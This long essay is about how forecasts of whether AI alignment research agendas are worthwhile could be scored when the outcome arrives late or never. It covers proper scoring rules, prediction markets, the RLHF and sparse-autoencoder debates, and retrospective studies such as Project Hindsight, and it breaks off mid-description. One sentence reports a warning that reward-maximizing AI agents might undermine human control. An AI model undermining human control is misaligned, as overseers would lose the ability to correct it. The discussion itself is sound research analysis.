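# Resolving forecasts of research value when the truth arrives late or never

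## How forecasts are scored, and what happens when the outcome is missing

A probability forecast states the chance that an event will happen as a number between 0 and 1. For example, a weather service might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.7. The next day, someone checks the rain gauge and records whether it rained, a step called resolution. Anyone can then compare the forecast with the outcome, and after enough days the service has a track record. The actual outcome, as opposed to anyone's opinion about it, is called the ground truth.

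The procedure is hard to apply when the question is whether a piece of research will prove worth doing. No instrument measures that, and the answer may take ten years to become clear, or never do so. Researchers and funders still make such forecasts, mostly without numbers, every time they pick one problem over another. The proposals for scoring these forecasts all start from the ordinary case, in which the outcome becomes known.

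### Scoring when the outcome arrives

Meteorologists got to the problem early. Forecasters at the US Weather Bureau knew the formulas by which their employer graded them, and some found it easier to work on the grade than on the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give a forecaster no reason to announce anything except what he thought would happen. For a yes/no event his score comes down to

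(p − o)²

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

Brier's version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice what most people now call the Brier score. In his worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the forecasts scored 0.19. Someone who could not tell the occasions apart, and so gave rain a probability of 0.3 every time, would have scored 0.42. The difference between the two scores measures what the forecaster knew about the individual occasions.

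The squaring matters because a simpler rule can reward exaggeration. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) considers paying a meteorologist p if it rains and 1 − p if it does not, where p is the probability of rain she reports. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives her an expected payment of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting 1.0 gives her 0.70. Under this rule, anyone who thinks an event more likely than not does best by claiming to be certain of it.

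Under the Brier score the same meteorologist faces these penalties:

| She says | If it rains | If it stays dry | Penalty she expects, believing 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes, whatever it is. If she believes the probability is b and reports p, her expected penalty is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p². The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives this expression with the sign reversed, as a reward. The expected penalty can be rewritten as (p − b)² + b(1 − b). The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event and doesn't depend on her report. The first term is the added penalty for reporting something other than b, and it is zero only when p = b.

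A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition as an inequality. S(P, Q) is the score that a forecaster who believes Q expects from reporting P, where higher scores are now better. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. Neyman reserves "proper" for the strict case. The looser definition includes a rule that scores every forecast zero, which gives forecasters no incentive to be honest.

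The other well-known proper rule is the logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back at least to I. J. Good in 1952. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened: ln p if the event occurred, ln(1 − p) if it did not. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. The two rules differ most on long shots. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 0.01 and another gave it 0.001, their Brier penalties are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. If most research agendas are long shots, and the interesting disagreement is whether a given one has a chance of one in a hundred or one in a thousand, the logarithmic score can separate the two opinions when the long shot succeeds. Its drawback is that a forecaster who gives 0 to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later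 forecast can offset.

A proper scoring rule favors honest forecasts only in expectation, so a short record can be very misleading. Suppose the true chance of each event is 0.7, and one forecaster honestly says 0.7 while a rival says 0.9. The rival gets the better Brier score on seven questions out of ten, on average, because the event usually happens and 0.9 is closer to 1. The honest forecaster's expected lead is only 0.04 per question. The two would need to forecast about 84 independent questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error.

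Forecasters also have to be compared on the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because some places and seasons have more predictable weather than others. A good average score may therefore reflect easy questions rather than skill. The usual correction rescales a forecaster's average against a reference forecast's average, but this generally makes the score improper. With the Brier score, however, the gain from reporting probabilities that differ from one's true beliefs becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

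### Prediction markets

A prediction market produces a probability from trades. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes the basic contract, which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 60 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 0.7 expects to gain ten cents on each contract and buys, while a trader who puts it at 0.5 sells. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, and the price at which they balance can be read roughly as the market's probability. One of the paper's examples is a 2003 contract that would pay $100 if Admiral John Poindexter lost his post at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, by the end of August. It traded at about $40 early on. On July 31 it jumped to around $80 within minutes of the first reports that he was about to resign, then fell back towards $50 as August passed without a departure. It closed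 at $96 on the day he published a letter giving August 29 as his departure date.

Markets and scoring rules are closely related. In the market scoring rule, a design Neyman describes, forecasters report one after another, and each receives their own score minus the previous forecaster's. Anyone who moves the forecast closer to the outcome makes money.

A market price is only roughly a probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's reading of prices as probabilities assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the average payoff and not its spread. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* reports that, for a broad class of models, the price is usually close to traders' average belief, though it is sometimes a biased estimate. There is now enough trading data to show where prices depart from probabilities. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi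 and Polymarket*, put trading on that year's US elections at $2.7 billion. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that Polymarket purchases at under 10 cents lost 19.3 cents on the dollar, which made long shots look overpriced. But the estimate is noisy. Its confidence interval includes zero, and the loss becomes a gain of 4.1 cents when related contracts are grouped by event and each event is given equal weight. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that prices of Kalshi's sports contracts matched the frequency of events in the middle of a contract's life but departed from it sharply near the end. A price of 5 cents on a long-shot research agenda would therefore be weak evidence that the chance is 5% rather than 3%.

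Prediction markets still need an outcome. Traders can sell their contracts early, but the contracts have value only because somebody will eventually declare a result and the exchange will pay out based on it.

### Why score forecasts about an alignment agenda

An alignment agenda is a multi-year line of research meant to make AI systems act as intended. One example is interpretability, in which researchers examine the insides of a trained network to try to work out what it is computing. Another aims to have AI systems help people check the work of other AI systems. Many such agendas compete for the same few researchers and the same grants, and a person who joins one usually gives it several years.

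Problem choice, such as deciding which agenda to join, is separate from how well the work is done. A team can do flawless work on a problem that turns out not to matter. Experienced researchers often have strong views about problem choice but cannot explain where those views come from. They talk of taste, or say that a direction feels dead. Newcomers and funders have no good way to tell whether such a feeling rests on twenty years of experience or on habit and the opinions of friends.

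A record of forecasts could test the feeling without anybody having to explain it. We can check whether it rains on 70% of the days when a meteorologist says 0.7 without knowing her reasoning. Similarly, a researcher who cannot say why an agenda will fail can still write down 0.1, and if such forecasts keep scoring well, other people have a reason to listen to the next one. Researchers would have to forecast mostly other people's agendas, because they commit to only a handful of their own in a career, far fewer than the 80 or so questions in the example above. Someone who forecasts their own project can also work harder to make the forecast come true.

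All of this requires someone to supply the outcome o. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 to the statement "agenda X, begun in 2026, will have been worth its cost by 2036". The Brier penalty will be 0.49 if the statement is true and 0.09 if it is false. The arithmetic is as easy as it was for rain, but no observation in 2036 will show which penalty applies.

### Reports that nobody can check at once

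Economists have a general theory of how to score forecasts when the outcome is missing. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes for rewarding honest reports when the person who asks cannot verify the answer. It groups the situations by who observes the truth and when.

In the mildest case, the outcome is only delayed. A manager who asks for a forecast of next quarter's demand will have the sales figures at the end of the quarter, and can then score the forecast with an ordinary proper scoring rule. In another case, the person asking never learns the outcome. Lehmann's examples include patients' reports of their side effects, the consequences of a policy that the government decided against, and forecasts so distant that the people involved may not live to see them resolved. A detective questioning eyewitnesses about a crime he did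 not see is in the same position. In the oddest case, the outcome is observed but can make the reward worthless. If an employee estimates the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and is to be rewarded afterwards, the employee will collect only if the firm survives, and so has an incentive to report a chance of zero.

Three of these four cases each cover part of research value. The eyewitness case has little bearing on it, since nobody has already seen what agenda X will be worth.

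Some of the truth about agenda X is merely late. By 2036 it should be possible to say whether the agenda's main technical claims held up and whether companies that build AI systems use its methods. Forecasts about those facts need only patience. (Ten years is an awkward length, longer than Lehmann's next quarter and shorter than the horizons on which everyone involved may be dead.)

Another part can never be observed. "Worth its cost" compares what happened when people worked on agenda X with what would have happened if the same people and money had gone to something else. Moving the date from 2036 to 2056 would not help, because the alternative will still not have happened. Lehmann's policy-maker has the same problem, seeing what followed from the decision taken but getting no evidence about the alternative.

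The last part resembles the case of the bankrupt firm. If alignment research as a whole fails badly enough, the failure may settle the question about agenda X but also leave nobody able to pay the forecasters, or leave the forecasters with no use for the money.

For the part of the outcome that is only late or expensive to establish, a funder can still reward honest forecasts by checking a random sample. Multiplying a proper scoring rule by a positive constant leaves it proper, and a fixed chance of being checked acts as such a constant. If a funder evaluates one agenda in ten, chosen at random, the meteorologist's expected penalties shrink from 0.25, 0.21, 0.25 and 0.30 to 0.025, 0.021, 0.025 and 0.030, and the honest forecast still has the smallest penalty. Lehmann gives the example of ten studies, where people will report honestly how likely each is to replicate as long as there is a chance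 that somebody will replicate at least one of them. Auditing one agenda in ten saves nine tenths of the evaluation work, but it also cuts the stakes to a tenth unless the funder raises the rewards to match. It doesn't help with the unobservable part, because an auditor who picks agenda X still has to decide what would have happened without it.

Lehmann prefers scoring against the truth, where it is available, to any scheme that scores forecasters against one another, because honest reporting is then the best strategy whatever the others say, at least for a risk-neutral forecaster. Where the truth is not available, there are four main alternatives to scoring against o. A panel of experts can look back at agenda X in 2036 and judge its value, and their verdict then counts as the outcome. A proxy measure, such as the number of later papers that cite the work or the number of developers that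 adopt it, can stand in for value and is available sooner. A prediction market can open now on what a named evaluator will conclude in 2036, which provides a price years before the verdict. Peer-based scoring drops the outcome and compares each forecaster's report with the reports of the others, but Lehmann finds the evidence for this approach sparse and weak so far.

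## What it means for an alignment agenda to have been worthwhile

One of the best-known products of alignment research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Manifold's market *Is RLHF good for AI safety?* would resolve to the majority answer in a poll of the site's users at the end of 2025. At one point that year the price stood at 42%. The market's description listed reasons on both sides (useful, better-behaved systems now, but hidden flaws and less time to prepare later) for voters to weigh, but did not define "good". A trader who believed that RLHF had improved chatbots and also brought a catastrophe closer would therefore not have known which side to buy. Commenters also disagreed about what counted as RLHF, and one wondered whether the poll would track the method's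 true impact.

A panel that met in 2036 to judge the statement "agenda X, begun in 2026, will have been worth its cost by 2036" would first have to decide what the statement meant.

### The choices inside "worth its cost"

Suppose an agenda takes 1 unit of effort, has a one in ten chance of producing 20 units of benefit, and otherwise produces nothing. It is a good choice given what people know at the start, because the expected gain is 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1. If people pursue ten such agendas, all ten are worthwhile given what was known at the start, but on average only one turns out to be worthwhile in hindsight. A person with excellent judgement about which problems to work on could therefore have a long run of failures.

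Results also differ from the difference an agenda makes. An agenda may produce a method that every AI company uses, while some other group would have produced the same method a month later. Write B₁ and H₁ for the benefits and harms in the world where people pursued agenda X, and B₀ and H₀ for those in the world where the same people and money went to something else. Then

difference made = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

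and the agenda was worth its cost if the result is positive. The cost needs no term of its own, because whatever the money would otherwise have bought is already part of B₀. By 2036 people can look up many of the facts behind B₁ and H₁, although putting a value on them takes judgement. B₀ and H₀ are the part that nobody can ever observe. Someone who counts gross results looks only at B₁. Someone who asks about the difference but ignores harms calculates B₁ − B₀.

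The last choice is whether B counts benefits to safety or benefits to the field. A benefit to safety is a lower chance that AI systems do serious damage by acting against people's intentions. A benefit to the field is better tools, knowledge and trained people for other researchers, whether or not anyone is safer yet. Together with the choices about timing, baseline and harms, this makes four choices with two options each, so the same sentence has sixteen possible readings.

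The world without the agenda can mean several things, and an agenda can compare well with one version and badly with another. In *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), the researcher Richard Ngo accuses the alignment community of having advanced AI capabilities (what systems can do, as opposed to whether they do what people intend) far more than alignment. One commenter asked what the ratio would have been if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research, which compares the community's record with a world that had no such research. Another doubted that any feasible route would have led to a much better ratio, which compares it with the best alternative that people could realistically have chosen.

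The most common complication is that somebody else would have done the work later. Suppose the delay would have been d years, and the work brings a benefit b and a harm h in each year that it exists. The difference made is then roughly (b − h) × d, so the delay changes its size but not its sign. People often forget this when they defend work by saying that someone would have done it anyway. In the discussion of Ngo's *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), a later essay in the same series, one commenter described the mistake as "a kind of accounting fraud", in which only the good effects count as due to one's own actions. The sign can change only if b and h vary over time, so that the early years bring more benefit or less harm than the later ones.

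### Human feedback

The argument over RLHF is largely about the early years of that research. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led alignment research there (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). He defended the net effect of his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

Christiano had never expected RLHF to be enough, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. But before 2017, he wrote, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper flaws. Building a working version let researchers study those flaws. It also gave them tools needed for more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and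 a person judges.

As for harm, he granted that RLHF made AI systems more useful and so hastened progress, but he thought the effect was small. He argued that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have turned to RLHF once it mattered commercially. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

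Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had just become very popular. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought that the chat format and easy access mattered much more. Another commenter argued that the work had made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and had done net harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that pointing to a harm does not show that it outweighs the benefits.

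Christiano was right about both halves of the dilemma, but his defence then depends on an unusual early period of a few years when safety researchers could build on RLHF but companies could not yet make much money from it. The best evidence that safety researchers could not build on it that early comes from Christiano himself. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the model size needed by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work didn't function well with GPT-3, so, as he acknowledged, people could have worked on something else and waited.

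Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, went further in 2026. RLHF was meant to be the first step toward better methods, and his essay argues that, to a first approximation, those methods never came. He also disputes that imitation would have worked as well as RLHF. He cites a test in which OpenAI's labellers preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, though another researcher, Beth Barnes, suggested to him that the small model had probably learned to suit those labellers in particular. He also cites Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which did not have RLHF and produced what he calls fairly unhinged outputs. But a commenter in the 2023 discussion had noted that the chatbot repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not, which weakens the example because it suggests the chatbot was poorly trained in general.

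The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems in tasks that people cannot easily check, replied that Christiano's arguments mostly looked solid in retrospect. The reply added that alignment work might have helped produce models that mostly refrain from causing havoc and whose written reasoning people can monitor, and that Ngo had to weigh such benefits before concluding that the work had made things worse. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of that to luck. He said that weighing the benefits would require counterfactuals that nobody can reliably evaluate, and he does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He is firmer in charging that researchers rationalized what they already wanted to do, which is a criticism of how they made the decision rather than of its results.

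Other assessments from 2026 leave the long-term benefit open. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models become better aligned as they become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) warned that training agents to maximize reward might lead them to undermine human control, and that recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano says he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. None of this contradicts his 2023 defence, which never claimed that RLHF would be sufficient. But the defence rested partly on later methods that RLHF was supposed to make possible, and those have not yet solved the problem.

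### Sparse autoencoders

A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and each number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry, or latent, would represent something a person could recognize. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale the method to larger models and to study its basic science. Later that year, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) noted the "recent excitement" and released a free collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, because training a full set cost too much for most researchers outside industry.

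In 2025 the team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) tested the method on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with tricks that were not in the training data. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all the numbers in the model's internal state at once. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector built on a single latent could not fit the training examples. One built on about twenty latents fitted them but did clearly worse than the probe on the new tricks, and further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

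The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It kept the autoencoders as a tool. They had helped the researchers spot flaws in their own data, such as formatting differences that gave the answer away, and the team saw promise in using them to audit models and investigate mysterious failures. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results in finding such flaws with simpler methods, though it did not rule out that the autoencoders could be useful for other tasks. In 2026 Ngo praised the early work of Anthropic's interpretability researchers but left out the work on sparse autoencoders.

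In these experiments, researchers could observe a small version of B₀ by running the autoencoder and its rival on the same task, but they could not do this for the agenda as a whole. Nobody knows what the people who worked on sparse autoencoders would have discovered otherwise, or whether anyone would have noticed how well linear probes perform if researchers had not needed something to compare the autoencoders with. "Over-invested" is also a narrower claim than "not worthwhile". It means that the last researchers to join would have done more good elsewhere, which can be true even if the first few did worthwhile work.

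### A danger that never appears

Some agendas prepare for a danger that may not exist. If it never appears, supporters can compare the agenda to fire insurance, which sensible people don't regret buying just because their house didn't burn down. Suppose the agenda costs 5 units, the danger has a 5% chance of arriving and would do 1,000 units of damage, and the agenda would prevent a fifth of that damage. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 10 units, twice the cost, even though there is a 95% chance that the danger never arrives and the 5 units are spent without preventing any damage.

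The comparison fails in one important respect. Insurers know how often houses burn down, while estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are mostly personal judgement. In the example the agenda breaks even at a probability of 2.5%, so someone who puts the danger at 2% should call it a waste and someone who says 5% should call it a bargain. Waiting hardly helps to decide between them. The first person expected the danger to stay away with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.95, and a ratio of 0.98 to 0.95 is next to no evidence. (Christiano's personal statement put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. Even if that figure is right, the likeliest outcome by far is that nothing of the kind happens in that time.)

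Good behaviour by current models does not settle whether an alignment agenda was worthwhile. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but that he remained very worried about future ones. A panel that sees no catastrophe in 2036 has to decide whether the agenda prevented one or none was ever coming, and the record may look the same in both cases.

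### Negative results and indirect credit

A research project can also be worthwhile because it shows that an idea doesn't work. If a year-long test by five people persuades fifty others to drop an unpromising method two years sooner, it takes 5 person-years and frees 100. But readers must be able to tell that the idea failed and not its execution, and Smith and colleagues warned that it is extremely hard to distinguish fundamental flaws in sparse autoencoders from fixable ones. They also wrote that no individual negative result was a strong reason to change course, and that they would not have changed course based on their own result alone, but several groups had reported disappointing results at around the same time.

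Credit is hard to divide among research projects whose effects depend on one another. If removing any one of four reports would not have changed what the field did, each made no difference by itself, although together they may have saved many years. When two teams' contributions are both essential to an advance, by contrast, each gets full credit, and the total is 200%. Christiano and Habryka ran into a version of this problem when they discussed how much of the investment in AI was due to ChatGPT. Christiano first objected that effects as large as the one Habryka proposed would add up to far more than the total variation in investment. He later corrected himself, because variances, not effects, have to add up. For example, if a hundred independent factors each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the standard deviation of the total is √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, not $1 trillion.

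Indirect results also need a rule. It seems fair to credit an agenda for later work it inspired, and the terms of one prediction market on an Alignment Research Center agenda do so even if the agenda itself fails. But the same rule has to cover harmful work the agenda inspired. According to Ngo, some researchers joined OpenAI's WebGPT project, which taught a model to look things up online, because they saw it as alignment work that would make models more honest. A researcher from around that team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Anyone who credits WebGPT with the honest models it inspired also has to count its part in ChatGPT's effect on the race between AI companies.

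Work that somebody decided not to do is the hardest to credit. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague said that its researchers had seen early in 2023 how to get more out of language models, for instance by giving them space to write out their thinking. They thought these ideas were likely to advance capabilities, so they did not write them up. He wrote that the group got "~zero credit" and had trouble keeping people and raising money. If the restraint delayed anything, it lowered H₁ relative to H₀, so it counts in full under a definition based on the difference made but not at all under one based on gross results. Another commenter noted that anyone can claim not to have done something. Somebody proposed publishing a hash of each withheld idea, a short code that commits the author to a text without revealing it, but another reply pointed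 out that proving the idea was any good would take a lot of extra work.

The answers for the four cases are set out below. Each row after the first judges by hindsight.

| Was it worthwhile? | RLHF | Sparse autoencoders | Danger that never appears | Clean negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given what people knew at the start | Disputed | Yes, while large gains seemed possible | Yes, if the risk was high enough | Yes, if the question was open |
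| Gross results for safety | Yes | Slight | No | No direct ones |
| Difference to safety, ignoring harms | Yes, if the early start helped | Not on the main tasks tested | No | Yes, if people moved to better safety work |
| Difference to safety, net of harms | Disputed | Not on the main tasks tested | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Difference to the field | Yes | Yes, in tools and lessons | Perhaps, through methods and training | Yes, if others would have gone on |

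### Is this only a matter of wording?

Up to a point, "worthwhile" is just a label for a bundle of more specific facts, and forecasters should predict those facts instead. In the exchange between Christiano and Habryka, Christiano called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting all spending on AI, including inside companies such as Google. Habryka put that total at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano found an increase of 2% to 5% plausible. But when they turned to how much the release of ChatGPT had brought forward the arrival of powerful AI, Christiano said one to four weeks and Habryka eight to sixteen. This remaining gap came from different beliefs about where the money would go and what would have happened without ChatGPT, not from different definitions.

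Ambiguous wording also distorts forecasters' scores. Two forecasters might agree on every fact about the agenda with a one-in-ten chance of a large success, yet read "worthwhile" differently. One takes it to mean that the agenda will turn out well and answers 0.1, while the other takes it to mean that the choice was sensible and answers 0.9. Both are right under their own reading. If the agenda fails and the panel judges by hindsight, the first receives a Brier penalty of 0.01 and the second 0.81. The difference of 0.80 is twenty times the honest forecaster's expected lead per question over the overconfident rival in the earlier example. A few ambiguous questions could therefore hide differences in skill.

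Replacing the label with specific facts doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to decide which facts matter and how much. A funder can make those decisions before anyone forecasts. For agenda X the question might read:

> In January 2037, a panel named in this question will decide by majority: "Are people safer from AI systems acting against human intentions than they would have been if, from January 2026, the staff and money of the projects listed here as agenda X had gone to agenda Y?" The panel will use everything known in January 2037. It will consider both the harm that has already happened and the risk that remains, and will subtract any harm the agenda did, including by speeding up AI capabilities. It will count negative results, as well as later work, good or bad, by other people who name agenda X as a source. If others would have done the same work later, it will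 count only the effect of doing it earlier. If there is no majority, the question is void.

The panel cannot observe what would have happened if agenda Y had been pursued instead, but naming Y tells the panel which alternative to estimate. The question no longer includes the phrase "worth its cost" because the comparison with Y already accounts for what was given up. If the danger that agenda X addresses has not appeared by 2037 but still might, the panel can answer yes on the grounds that X reduced the remaining risk. If the panel concludes that the danger was never real, the answer is no unless the work helped in some other way.

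Whether the choice was sensible in 2026 needs a separate question, judged by a panel that sees only what people knew then. Value to the field also needs its own question. The forecasters who answered 0.1 and 0.9 could then both give 0.1 to the question above and 0.9 to the one about the choice.

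## Retrospective panels: asking experts years later

Governments and charities have run retrospective reviews of research since the 1960s, mostly to decide what to fund next. A panel on agenda X would have to do much the same work, although nobody designed those reviews to score forecasts.

### From an old forecast to a verdict

When people make the forecasts in 2026, someone must also list the agendas and the projects that belong to each. By 2036 the successful agendas may have absorbed the best results of related agendas, and the unsuccessful ones may have changed names or disappeared. An organizer who wrote the list then would mostly remember the famous agendas.

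The next job is to gather the record. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how investigators did this for American weapons. They asked an engineer where an idea had come from, then asked the person the engineer named, and so on until they reached the originator. Companies readily provided reports of their own contributions. Government laboratories had often lost the staff, lacked the old records, and had less reason to help. An alignment panel would have the same trouble with a two-person project that broke up in 2029. It would help if every project on the list wrote a short note each year on what it had tried and dropped.

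The judges need to know the field without having a stake in the answer. Hindsight relied on the Defense Department's own staff, partly because young scientists lacked the background and partly because companies might not open their files to an outside contractor. In a field as small as alignment, most people who understand an agenda have worked on it, on a rival agenda, or with someone who did. Judges can recuse themselves from particular cases, but different judges may still reach different verdicts, and all of them will know how the research turned out.

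Judges can grade each agenda, rank the agendas, say which of two did more good, or estimate the difference an agenda made. Grading is quick, but a 7 out of 9 settles a yes/no forecast only if someone set a cut-off beforehand. A ranking can settle whether agenda X finished in the top quarter, though even the top agenda may not have been worth its cost. Comparing two agendas is easier than ranking forty, but forty agendas make 780 pairs, so the organizers would have to infer most of the order from a sample. An estimate of the difference made answers the question about agenda X directly, but it is the hardest judgment to give because nobody can observe what would have happened without the agenda.

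The best forecast depends on how the judges' answers are combined. Suppose a forecaster expects each of nine judges to answer yes with probability 0.6, independently of the others. If the majority decides, her best forecast is 0.73. If the outcome o is the share of judges who answer yes, her best forecast is 0.6, because forecasting the expected value of o minimizes the expected Brier score even when o is a fraction.

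The organizers should also fix the panel's date in advance. Otherwise, they could wait until an agenda they favour succeeds. Reviews that recur on a schedule, such as the UK's Research Excellence Framework for universities and the annual review on LessWrong, avoid this problem. Finally, the panel has to publish the result of every case, including those it could not decide. If it publishes only the interesting ones, the forecasters' scores will depend on what the panel found interesting.

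### Tracing back from successes

Hindsight's teams studied 20 weapon systems, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo and a cargo aircraft. In each system, they looked for science or technology that its predecessor had not used and traced it back to "events", each made up of a new idea and the work done to test it. In about three months per system, they documented 710 events, which they estimated to be between a third and a half of what a more exhaustive search might have found.

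They found very little evidence that recent undirected research, meaning science done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem, had led to better weapons. Of the 686 events with usable data, only 9% were in the department's "research" category, and nearly all the others were some form of development.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for a good deal of undirected research, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It followed five innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for trapping molecules in a frozen solid). It concluded that all five originated in "nonmission" research, done without special regard for its application. About 70% of the events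 on its charts were nonmission research.

Part of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight's teams counted only work done after 1945, which gave them about twenty years, while some of the events in TRACES date from the 1850s. The TRACES charts allow a rough estimate of the effect. Twenty years before an innovation, 70% of its nonmission events had already happened, but only 38% of the research aimed at a specific application had. If 70 of 100 events are nonmission, a twenty-year limit keeps 21 of those 70 and at least 19 of the other 30, perhaps nearly all of them, since product development tends to come last. The nonmission share therefore falls from 70% to between 41% and 53%.

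That is a large drop, but the figure is still far above Hindsight's 9%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. TRACES covered inventions that were new to the world, up to their first appearance, while Hindsight mostly covered improved versions of existing weapons. A new missile depends on Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations as much as the old one did, so a method that counts only what changed between the two leaves out their work.

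Zach Pirtle and Jared Moore, who compared the two projects in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), think the time limit was defensible. The number of events in Hindsight's systems fell off well before the limit, which suggests that the teams did not miss much slightly older work. Pirtle and Moore also point out that the TRACES researchers had more freedom in classifying events and might have classified some of what Hindsight called "technology" as nonmission research.

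Each sponsor's study favoured the kind of research it paid for. In *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, Lane (2023) accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit the Defense Department's results. But the Defense Department's own conclusions were more limited than their reputation suggests. Directed basic research had taken about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected work had taken twenty or more, so the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering conceded that the study allowed no valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected science. The two projects can both be right, since Hindsight examined how engineers improve a weapon within twenty years and TRACES examined where new kinds of device come from.

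The look-back period also matters for agenda X. Only 15% of the nonmission events in TRACES took place in the last ten years before the innovation. A panel that met ten years after any of the other 85% would have found no innovation to credit it with. A theoretical alignment agenda begun in 2026 could be in the same position in 2036. AI moves faster than electron microscopy did. Human feedback went from early research to ChatGPT in only about five years, but it was an unusually practical idea.

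In a well-known study of the same type in medicine, Comroe and Dripps (1976) traced the sequence of discoveries that led to ten major advances. People still argue about the result, and Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010) answered one critic more than thirty years later.

All three studies started from successes, which limits what they can teach anyone about choosing problems. Hindsight describes several cases in which a researcher's peers disagreed with his approach, and he had to move away and find new funding before the idea succeeded. At least four of these ideas became dominant technologies. These cases don't show whether funders should back people whose colleagues reject them, because the teams did not look for researchers who left in the same way and failed. Backing such people would be a good policy if four out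 of five had succeeded, but a terrible one if only four out of four hundred had.

If every agenda in the sample succeeded, the sample can't be used to score forecasts, because the outcome o is always 1 and a forecaster who gives every agenda a probability of 1.0 gets a perfect score.

### Following grants forward

Project Retrosight, run by the research institute RAND Europe with Brunel University, started from grants instead. Wooding, Hanney and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research*, listed 1,347 grants for heart and stroke research that funders in Australia, Canada and the UK had awarded between 1989 and 1993. By then, at least 14 years had passed since each project started. The team surveyed the lead researchers and sorted the grants of those who replied into eight groups per country, according to whether the work was basic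 or clinical, the grant large or small, and the apparent benefit high or low. They drew one grant at random from each group, then added four Canadian cases and one British case, for a total of 29.

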